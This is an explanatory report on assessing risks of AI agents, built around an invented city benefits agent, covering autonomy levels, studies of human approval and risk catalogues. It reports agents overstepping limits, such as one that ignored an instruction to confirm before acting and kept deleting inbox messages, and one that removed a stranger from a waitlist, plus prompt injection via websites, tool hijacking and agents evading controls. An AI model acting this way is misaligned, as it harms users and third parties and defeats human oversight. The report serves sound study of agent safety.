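# Risk assessment for AI agents: anticipating unwanted behaviour and measuring its impact on fundamental rights

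## What is assessed, for whom and in what order

An AI agent is an AI system that plans, uses tools and carries out several steps towards a goal with limited human involvement. Businesses and public bodies use agents to answer customers, screen job applications, write software and pay invoices. Assessing an agent's risks means working out how it could harm people, how likely and severe each harm would be, and whether its safeguards are good enough for it to be put into use and kept in use. Engineers have long assessed machinery and medical devices in the same way. Agents are harder to assess because harm can result from a long series of actions that each look unremarkable, and because it can affect people's legal rights as well as their health or property.

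Much of the vocabulary comes from European Union law, especially the AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024. Its main obligations apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in certain listed categories, such as those used in decisions about public benefits.

### What makes a system an agent

The AI Act does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that people use the term loosely for different kinds of things, but takes the view that the Act's general definition of an AI system covers agents. It adds that the Commission's thinking on the subject is still preliminary.

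*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of an agent based on five functions. An agent plans by breaking a goal into smaller tasks and ordering them. It uses outside tools, such as databases, web browsers or email. It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, though the degree varies, from agents that ask for confirmation before every action to agents that run through a whole task unattended. It changes things in other systems, for instance by sending a message or making a payment. It also adjusts to results, so after a failed step it may try again, change its approach or pass the matter to a person.

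Other definitions are narrower. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, counts a system as an agent only if a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) controls it and it has a memory that lasts between interactions. This excludes conventional automation, even a badly written payment program that could do a lot of damage. The five functions are probably the better guide for an assessor, since something can go wrong in each of them.

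A chatbot lacks most of them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, gives the example that a language model can describe investment strategies, while an agent can place the trades. If a chatbot gives bad advice, a person can still decide not to follow it, but an agent may make a bad trade without anyone checking it first. The study also distinguishes between an agent's tools, which determine what it can do, and its configuration, which determines how much of that it does without asking. An assessor needs to know both, because the same language model can be used in a harmless chatbot and in an agent with access to a bank account.

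A scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about a person and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Its developers can compare those numbers with what borrowers went on to do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that many agent tasks have no comparable standard for checking the agent's decisions. Its example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single decision is plainly correct.

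They also describe a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what the staff wanted. But it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the shop had lost money. With improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Newer models may well run shops better, but the difficulty for an assessor remains. A check on single transactions could have passed most of them, because shops normally give discounts, and good results in one office were a poor guide to results in the next.

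### A city's benefits agent

In this invented example, a city pays a welfare benefit to 40,000 people with incomes below a certain limit, and an AI agent handles the routine casework. The agent reads applications, queries income registers, writes to recipients and can suspend payments. It reviews every recipient once a month, or 480,000 reviews a year.

All five functions are present. In a monthly review, the agent decides which records to look up and in what order, queries the register, and concludes without a caseworker's approval that someone's income has risen. It then suspends the payment and sends a letter. If the recipient replies with a payslip, it looks at the case again. The agent can stop a payment itself, whereas a chatbot on the city's website might misinform people about the rules, and a scoring model might rank the wrong files first for a caseworker to review.

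At this scale, a fault that shows up in one review out of 10,000 would affect 48 reviews a year, yet a trial on 300 randomly chosen cases would have only about a 3 per cent chance of revealing it.

The invented agent goes further than the benefits systems in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). One of those systems supports social insurance decisions by working out health classifications from patients' data. Another transcribes and summarises conversations between applicants and caseworkers. FRA links both to the entry in the AI Act's list for systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits, or that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agent that suspends payments fits that entry much more clearly than a transcription tool does.

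### Who builds it and who uses it

Most agents are built on a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many different products. The system consists of the instructions, tools, permissions, memory and interface that they build around the model. The model in the benefits agent can suspend benefits only because somebody connected it to the city's payment software. Nannini and colleagues stress that the law places one set of duties on the company behind the model and another on those responsible for the system.

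The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the two main roles on the system side. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the invented case, the software company that sells the agent is its provider and the city is the deployer. If the city had commissioned the agent and put it into service under its own name, it would hold both roles. Holding both is fairly common in this field. Of the nine interviews that FRA's researchers held about public benefits, five were with organisations that both developed and used their systems.

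The provider also states the system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Whether a system is high-risk under the law depends largely on that purpose.

The division of roles matters for assessment because each party knows different things. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model providers tend to have the most technical expertise, while system providers and deployers know more about the setting. A model provider cannot foresee every risk that appears once somebody has given the model particular tools in a particular workplace. The software company can test what the agent does when a register lists the same salary twice, but it is unlikely to know how many of the city's recipients have no savings to cover a missed month, or how long the city takes to answer a complaint. An assessment by either the company or the city alone would therefore be incomplete.

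### Harm, hazard, risk and rights

Harm is damage to a person's health, safety, property or rights. Rights are a fairly recent addition. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, includes health, property and the environment in its definition of harm, but not rights. A recipient who gets a suspended payment back within a week may have lost little money, but if the letter gave no reasons and no way to object, the recipient's rights have still been harmed, and an assessment that counts only financial loss will miss this.

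A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The benefits agent is in such a state whenever it has an outdated income figure and the power to act on it. Harm occurs if the agent suspends the payment, the recipient depends on the money and nobody notices in time.

Risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The AI Act and the ISO/IEC guide define it in almost the same words, though how well this definition suits rights is disputed. The guide divides probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting that harm. For the city, this means asking how many recipients have a wrong figure on file, how often the agent suspends a payment because of one, and how often a caseworker or the recipient puts it right before the rent is due.

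Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and it is never zero. The ISO/IEC guide defines tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, so measurement alone cannot set the limit.

A fundamental right is a right that the law guarantees to every person. In the EU, the main list is the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which took full legal effect in December 2009. FRA's *What are fundamental rights?* explains that the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, though EU law affects much of national policy. FRA wants assessors of any AI system to consider at least privacy and data protection, equality and non-discrimination, and the right to an effective remedy, meaning a real chance to challenge a decision. A benefits agent also affects the right to social security and social assistance.

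### The order of the steps

The ISO/IEC guide sets out a loop. The assessor identifies the users and anyone else affected, then the intended use and the misuse one can reasonably foresee, then the hazards. After that comes an estimate of each risk, and if a risk is not tolerable, the assessor reduces it and goes round again. FRA proposes a shorter sequence centred on people: describe the system and its purpose, identify who is likely to be affected, assess and reduce the effects on their rights, and make a final judgement. The guide leaves out rights, and FRA's sequence has no separate stage for testing how a system behaves over many steps. Combined, and with such a stage added, they give an order that suits agents:

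1. Describe the system. Nannini and colleagues regard a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons as the provider's basic task. For the city, the affected persons include recipients' children, who never deal with the agent at all.
2. Find risk scenarios. A risk scenario is a described chain from a cause, through the agent's behaviour, to a harm to identified people. An employer corrects a payslip, the register shows both versions, the agent reads this as a doubled income and suspends the payment, and a family falls behind with the rent.
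3. Test behaviour. The testers run the whole agent, with its tools connected to copies of the real systems, through cases like that one. They repeat the runs, vary the details and also try to deceive it.
4. Judge the effect on rights. Somebody has to establish which rights a wrongful suspension touches, how seriously and for whom, and whether the city could justify it.
5. Combine likelihood and severity, so that the city can see which scenarios need attention first.
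6. Add safeguards. The ISO/IEC guide ranks them: a safer design comes first, then protective devices, then information for users. The city could take away the agent's power to suspend payments. Failing that, it could hold every suspension until a caseworker confirms it. A warning in the staff manual comes last.
7. Decide whether the residual risk is acceptable given the benefits, and whether some way of doing the work without AI would serve as well.
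8. Reassess when the model, the tools, the data or the agent's memory change, and when complaints come in.

Step 6 ranks the measures this way because built-in measures usually keep working, whereas protective devices fail and people ignore instructions. This reasoning is relevant to human oversight, which FRA's interviewees relied on heavily to deal with risks to rights. FRA warns against making oversight the only safeguard, partly because people tend to trust a system's output too much. A caseworker who has confirmed several hundred correct suspensions in a row may not check the next one very carefully.

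In practice the steps overlap. Testing reveals scenarios nobody had thought of, and a safeguard can create a new risk. For example, suspensions awaiting confirmation can pile up, and the city may later demand several months of overpaid benefit from people who have already spent it. The provider also cannot finish the work before the sale. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that those who manage an agent's risks have to keep refining their work during deployment, because some risks exist only then.

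Organisations seem most likely to skip step 4. FRA's researchers held 26 interviews with providers and deployers in five EU countries between summer 2024 and early 2025, and found none who assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risk, and some also checked for bias. The sample is small, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the fundamental rights impact assessment required of certain deployers, did not yet apply. Still, the gaps were basic. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

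## Autonomy and how it is graded

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Assessors record it in the first step of an assessment, when they describe the system. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision that developers can change without changing the model, tools or surroundings. For example, the invented benefits agent could suspend a payment by itself or wait for a caseworker, using the same model and registers.

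### Capability, permissions and goals

Capability is how well an agent does its tasks, while autonomy depends on how much it does without consulting anyone or being checked. Even a weak agent has a lot of autonomy if it does simple work that nobody checks. Researchers often use a single measure for both. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex class of tasks it completes with a success rate above a chosen threshold. This level could help a manager decide what to delegate, but it doesn't show whether anyone approves the agent's actions. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests.

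Permissions determine what an agent can technically access. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" to cover the agent's tools, access rights and the systems it can communicate with. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unattended all day but can only use a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very few permissions. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

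Goals differ in complexity and breadth. An agent with a complex goal has to break it into parts and adapt its plan over a long period. *How are AI agents used?* points out that this ability depends on the agent's model and memory, not its tools. Breadth is the range of tasks an agent can take on. The benefits agent has a narrow remit because it handles one benefit, but each review takes several steps.

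### Five roles for the person

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role its user plays. The right-hand column applies their levels to the invented city.

| Level | Role of the person | What the person does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | A caseworker reviews the file and asks the agent to fetch an income record |
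| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time | The agent compares registers while the caseworker rings the employer |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and acts | The agent runs the review and asks how to treat irregular earnings |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off | The agent prepares a suspension and the caseworker confirms or rejects it |
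| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | The agent suspends the payment and sends the letter |

A consultant can still change the direction of the work, whereas an approver mostly accepts or rejects what the agent has already worked out. Feng and colleagues think level 4 suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions, and level 1 suits expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences. They suspect that the risks of level 5 outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed test environments and for tasks so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

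*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the scale for self-driving cars into a six-point scale from no autonomy to full autonomy. Its grades describe how many tasks a system can perform independently, so they also depend on capability. The five roles are easier to check, because an assessor can look at who has to act before the agent can continue.

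Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. An outside body would then run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate. If the benefits agent gained a tool for reclaiming overpayments, its provider would have to apply again.

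It is less clear how the outside body would test for a level. In the proposed "assisted evaluation", the agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a target success rate, a standby user gives it approvals, then advice, then more active help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. But an agent that can do every task alone would be graded level 5 even if its developers had built it to wait for approval, so the procedure seems to measure capability rather than autonomy. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the agent's orchestration code instead, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent. In the city's case, this should show whether a suspension has to wait for confirmation, though Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how the user and the agent interact.

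A deployer's settings can also change an agent's autonomy level after certification. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a product from the software company HubSpot in which agents need approval for actions by default. Customers can change this default, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

### Four dimensions of agency

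In *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework*, Fina presents the AI Agent Risk Management Framework as a tool for developers. Autonomy is one of its four dimensions. Of the other three, efficacy is how much real-world impact the agent can have, goal-directedness is the complexity of the objectives it can pursue and revise, and generality is how widely it can apply its skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had earlier used almost the same four dimensions.

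Efficacy comes closest to permissions, but it also depends on the agent's skill and environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it from E.0 to E.5 with a matrix that combines the agent's causal impact, from observation only to comprehensive, with its environment, which can be simulated, mediated by people, or physical. An agent with limited powers over physical objects gets E.3, the same as one with intermediate powers that works through people. The benefits agent fits none of these environments well, because it stops real payments without human help but handles no physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix initial guidance and suggest that it might be improved by adding speed, scale and reversibility, all of which matter for a suspended payment.

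The framework rates each risk on all four dimensions and averages the ratings. Fina's example is people forming one-sided emotional attachments to agents that simulate human company. The average rating for this risk is high, and safeguards such as disclosing that the agent is a computer program reduce it to medium. Averaging would work less well for the benefits agent. Its narrow remit would earn a low rating for generality, which would lower the average without reducing the harm to a family left unable to pay the rent.

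### How much autonomy agents get in use

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic and mostly concern Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. They seem to approve fewer actions in advance and instead watch the agent and step in.

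Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of them, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true shares of actions involving a person are probably lower.

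How much autonomy an agent has can also depend on the kind of decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, while the agent made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average.

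The evidence is more limited outside programming. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in live or pilot use and drew on 20 interviews with development teams. In 68 per cent of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The data are from 2025, and respondents came largely from the researchers' own professional networks. Staufer and colleagues used public information to apply the five levels to 30 widely used products. They rated browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were often at level 1 or 2 while a customer was designing an agent, and at levels 3 to 5 once an incoming email or a changed record could trigger it. For four of the products, they found no documented way to stop the agent.

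Agents' permissions have also grown. *How are AI agents used?* estimates from download figures that tools that change things, rather than read or analyse them, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Whether human approval works

The safety of a level 4 agent depends on how attentive its approver is. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, but the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.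 An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic reported these results while explaining why it had made that classifier the default, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so people guarding their own systems may do better. These caveats explain the low overall refusal rate more easily than its decline over a session.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a better result from people outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of the seven. One of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, was reasonable to approve, but they also approved about a third of the other six, which included reading private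 messages and permanently deleting a work file. A second group set standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40 per cent, mainly because they chose "ask me" for most rules and then said yes when asked. Both groups reported high levels of control, so a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that the supervision works.

Human approval can be weak for several reasons. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to fatigue, excessive trust in a system's output, which FRA also warns about, and the loss of skills that people no longer practise. They note that an approver has to judge each step as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's whole plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds pressure to deliver as another reason and warns against interpreting repeated approval as growing trust. The request can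 also omit information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

People may pay more attention to an agent's requests if it asks better questions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. The city's staff would probably pay more attention to a screen that reads "suspend €600 for a family of four; two registers disagree" than to a case number and a button, but this is a guess. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and none of the studies above took place in a benefits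 office.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a caseworker approves 300 suspensions a day without reading them. Even with no other duties, they would have only 90 seconds for each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The agent is designed to operate at level 4, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at that level. In practice, the caseworker is only an observer. An assessor should record both the designed level and the actual one. The city could find the actual level by adding a few suspensions it knows to be wrong to the queue and counting how many the caseworker stops.

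In another version, the benefits agent cannot change payments itself but can send instructions to a finance agent that can. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI system, so the finance agent could count as level 4 by asking the benefits agent to approve each change, even though no person has decided anything. It makes more sense to grade the two agents as one system and count only people as approvers. The benefits agent's action space then includes the finance agent's permissions, since it can change payments through the finance agent.

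The third agent announces each suspension and goes ahead unless somebody stops it within an hour. It falls between levels 4 and 5 because a person can stop the suspension but doesn't have to approve it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that asking a person after an irreversible act only notifies them and gives them no control. This agent gives notice before it acts, so a caseworker can stop it, but only if they are on duty, see the message and can look into the case in time. When no caseworker is on duty, such as at three in the morning, the agent is at level 5.

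### The benefits agent in two configurations

In the automatic configuration, the agent suspends payments itself and caseworkers handle complaints. Its suspensions are at level 5, even though staff can reverse them later. In the confirmation configuration, a caseworker must confirm each suspension, so suspensions are at level 4. This is intermediate autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because the agent does most of the work but needs a person to make the critical decision. In both configurations, the agent queries registers and writes routine letters unattended, so a single grade for the whole agent would hide differences between its tasks.

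Goal-directedness and generality stay the same, but efficacy falls along with autonomy because the agent now affects payments only through a person. An average of the four dimensions would therefore count the same caseworker's effect twice, and both reductions would be lost if that caseworker stopped reading.

Where the city puts the hold also matters. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A benefits agent that has only been told to wait still has permission to suspend payments. If the payment software refuses any suspension without a caseworker's confirmation, the agent cannot act alone, whatever its instructions.

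### Does more autonomy mean more risk?

The usual argument is that a more autonomous agent does more harm because it faces fewer human checks, so more of its harmful errors reach people.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that higher autonomy is possible only with less frequent or weaker oversight, which is nearly true by definition. But other checks can replace approval. For example, experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, and a classifier can screen each action.

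The second premise depends on how good the human checks are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that unattended agents need to be more reliable because nobody can stop an error before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. This assumes that the person using the assistant checks its work attentively. If the benefits agent proposed 100 wrongful suspensions, caseworkers would stop about 60 if they caught errors at the same rate as Yan's participants, but only about 14 at the rate of Anthropic's testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This is the opposite of what one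 would expect if manual approval were the stronger check, although flagged sessions are not a random sample.

The third premise, that the errors which get through do similar harm, fails when agents have different permissions. In Anthropic's sample, agents that monitored the health of computer systems scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are Claude's estimates and are useful mainly for comparison, but the objection to the premise does not depend on them. An unattended agent that can only send appointment reminders might annoy all 40,000 of the city's recipients. An agent that asks before every action but has full access to the payment database could stop all their payments after one careless approval.

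For the same agent with the same permissions and tasks, removing a check that works still raises the risk. This is why some scoring formulas multiply autonomy by impact. It is also a reason for the city to look at permissions before it hires more approvers.

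## Risk scenarios and the catalogues they are drawn from

An agent's permissions show what it could damage. To work out how that damage might happen, assessors write risk scenarios that trace the steps from a cause, through the agent's behaviour, to a harm to identified people.

The term "risk scenario" comes from information security. According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022 Main Changes and Implications*, the 2022 edition of the international standard on information security risk introduced it for the events that lead from an initial cause to an unwanted consequence. *Describe the risk scenarios*, a page on the New Zealand government site Digital.govt.nz, has a template with separate fields for the cause, the event and the impact. In the invented city's payslip case, the cause is a corrected payslip that appears twice in the income register, the event is the suspension and the impact is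 the rent arrears.

Neither version requires the assessor to identify the people who suffer the harm. This is a serious omission for agents, because those people may have nothing to do with the system. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user in Australia. It changed the booking system without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The assessor can identify the people harmed without naming individuals, and a group such as tenants without savings is enough.

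Several related terms cover only part of the chain. In the payslip case, the hazard is that the agent has a doubled income figure and the power to act on it. A failure mode is a way a system fails, here by counting one salary twice. A threat is somebody or something that could exploit a weakness, usually an attacker. The payslip case has none, but a fraudster who uploaded a forged payslip would be one. A risk category, such as "privacy risks", groups similar scenarios. The city can estimate how often a specific scenario like the payslip error will happen and look for points at which to interrupt it, which it cannot do for a whole category.

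### Hazards, people and areas of use

*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) takes its account of risk from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and later work on climate risk. The account has four parts. The hazard is the source of possible harm. Exposure refers to the people, goods or rights that the hazard could reach, and vulnerability is whatever makes them more likely to suffer harm. Response means the existing measures that reduce the risk. The city's recipients who have jobs are exposed to the payslip error, and so are their children. A recipient with three months' savings is much less vulnerable than one with none, and an emergency payment within a day would be a response.

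The factors behind each part can add up independently, compound each other or trigger each other. A recipient who has no savings and reads the city's language poorly may be in far more trouble than someone with only one of these problems. A suspended payment can lead to rent arrears, then eviction, and then a child changing schools.

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by area of use. Novelli and colleagues, writing about the draft Act, object that this fixes the level of risk in advance, so the rules may be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. They would apply the Act's four levels (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) to scenarios instead, so the same system could be high-risk in one scenario and minimal-risk in another. In public benefits, for example, a tool that transcribes interviews and an agent that suspends payments fall in the same area, but the agent's scenarios are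 much worse.

A provider has to know its legal duties before it sells an agent, which is difficult when vulnerability and response vary from city to city. A city that set its own risk level could also pick mild scenarios. Novelli and colleagues consider it more feasible for deployers to use scenarios more modestly, to contest a high-risk classification or to manage their own risks. They offer a general framework but do not test whether it gives better estimates. Even so, their argument for using scenarios to assess risk does not depend on changing the legal categories, and the Act as adopted still lists areas of use.

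### Starting from known risks

Assessors can take a catalogue of known risks and ask how each entry might occur in their own system, so they rarely have to start from scratch.

In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley published the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which extends a general framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile has seven risk categories, including discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, and loss of control. Some of the risks are specific to agents. For example, one agent's error can spread when other agents reuse its output, and the detailed logs that make an agent traceable can also be used for surveillance.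 According to the profile, capabilities can also be more dangerous in combination than separately.

The second catalogue is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. It has five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs.
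- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up, such as checking a permission once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks include an agent reaching its goal in a way nobody intended.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why the system acted as it did.

The agencies illustrate each category with a short scenario. In the scenario for privilege risks, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acted through the agent's account. This is nearly a complete risk scenario, although the harm falls on the organisation rather than members of the public.

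The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Suspending welfare payments is risky and sensitive, so a city that took this advice literally would abandon the project before writing any scenarios.

The third catalogue comes from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, list these risks:

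1. An attacker changes the agent's goal.
2. The agent misuses its tools.
3. Someone abuses its identity or privileges.
4. Outside components turn out to be compromised.
5. The agent runs code that nobody expected.
6. Someone plants false information in its memory or context.
7. Agents communicate insecurely.
8. Failures cascade.
9. People trust the agent too much.
10. The agent goes rogue.

Six of the ten scenarios include a real incident as an example. These incidents show that such things happen, but not how likely they are in a benefits office.

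Turning a catalogue entry into a scenario requires local knowledge. For the sixth entry, the city would first have to find out what information its agent stores. If the agent keeps notes on employers, a false note that one firm's payslips are unreliable could lead it to suspend payments to that firm's workers for months.

### Starting from what the agent can do

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) work in the other direction in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. Their Agentic Risk & Capability Framework, developed in Singapore, starts from the agent's capabilities, meaning the actions it can carry out by itself with its tools and resources, such as running code or making payments, rather than how well it performs them. They prefer capabilities to a list of tools because many tools do the same job, one tool can do many jobs, and new tools keep appearing.

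The method has six steps:

1. Describe the agent's components (model, instructions, tools and memory), the design of the whole system (how its agents are connected, who has access to what, and how staff monitor it) and its capabilities. The framework has 13 kinds of capability, including planning, official communication, business transactions and managing files and data.
2. Look up the risks of each element in a register. An entry combines the element with a failure mode and at least one of nine kinds of impact, which Khoo and colleagues call "hazards". There are three failure modes: the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions.
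3. Score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood in the particular setting.
4. Set a minimum score for each and drop the risks that fall below either.
5. Adopt the safeguards that the register lists for the remaining risks. Some are compulsory, others can be adapted, and a third group is recommended for high-risk systems.
6. Judge the residual risk, including any that arises when capabilities interact.

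Khoo and colleagues apply this to an imaginary research assistant that searches the web and writes reports. They find 38 applicable risks. Keeping only those that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood leaves 10, which require 17 safeguards. One of the 10 is that a malicious website slips instructions to the agent. It scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have done it repeatedly and need no access to the system. The safeguards include filtering web content before the model reads it.

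The second example, an agent that builds web applications, has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 remain. This is partly because the agent can do more and partly because its hypothetical owner sets the minimum likelihood at 3. The length of the final list therefore depends on the owner's caution as well as on the agent.

Excluding risks that score below a minimum likelihood could be a mistake in the benefits office. With so many reviews, even a fault rare enough for the city to drop at step 4 could affect dozens of families a year, some of them without savings.

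### Both methods in the benefits office

The benefits agent plans its reviews, chooses which registers to query, handles files and sends official letters. Its power over payments fits the framework less well. The risk register's entries on business transactions cover unauthorised transactions and leaked credentials, but the city mainly worries that an authorised agent will wrongly withhold money.

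The table shows where each method would lead an assessor to six invented scenarios.

| Scenario | Starting from known risks | Starting from capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The register shows a corrected payslip twice, and the agent suspends the payment | Loosely, as a cascading failure | Yes, as misreading an unfamiliar interface |
| Someone takes over the tool that translates letters and uses the agent's access to suspend payments | Yes, as a privilege risk | Yes, as a compromised tool or excessive permissions |
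| The city rewards quick decisions, so the agent suspends payments whenever the evidence is unclear | Yes, as a behaviour risk | Loosely, as poor alignment with the city's aims |
| A letter gives the wrong deadline for objecting | Loosely, as misinformation | Yes, as an inaccurate official statement |
| A recipient objects, but nobody can explain the suspension | Yes, as an accountability risk | Yes, as missing decision records |
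| The agent follows the rules and suspends the payment of a recipient who is in hospital and has not answered a letter | No | No |

The catalogues of known risks help assessors identify attacks and perverse incentives. The capability method is better for finding ordinary errors, because the assessor has to go through everything the agent does, including routine work such as reading a register. A security specialist using only the OWASP list might never consider that the agent could get the deadline in a letter wrong.

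Both methods miss the hospital case because nothing in the system fails. The framework of Khoo and colleagues requires a failure mode for every risk, so an assessor can register harm from an agent that works as intended only by treating the city's rule as a faulty instruction. The framework's nine kinds of impact include biased decisions and danger to users, but not loss of income or of the chance to object.

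An assessor who asked Novelli and colleagues' questions about exposure and vulnerability would probably find the hospital case, because they would have to consider who might be unable to answer a letter. The city could therefore start with the agent's capabilities, check the resulting scenarios against the catalogues of known risks, and then ask who would be least able to cope in each one. It should also ask this about suspensions that are correct under the rules.

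### Whether the listed controls would work

Catalogues usually recommend controls as well as listing risks, but the controls may be less safe for an assessor to copy. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* praises the Berkeley profile's account of the risks but criticises its controls. It argues that they are meant for agents that work through long plans, delegate tasks and may get around attempts to control them, yet rest on the assumption that agents won't behave this way.

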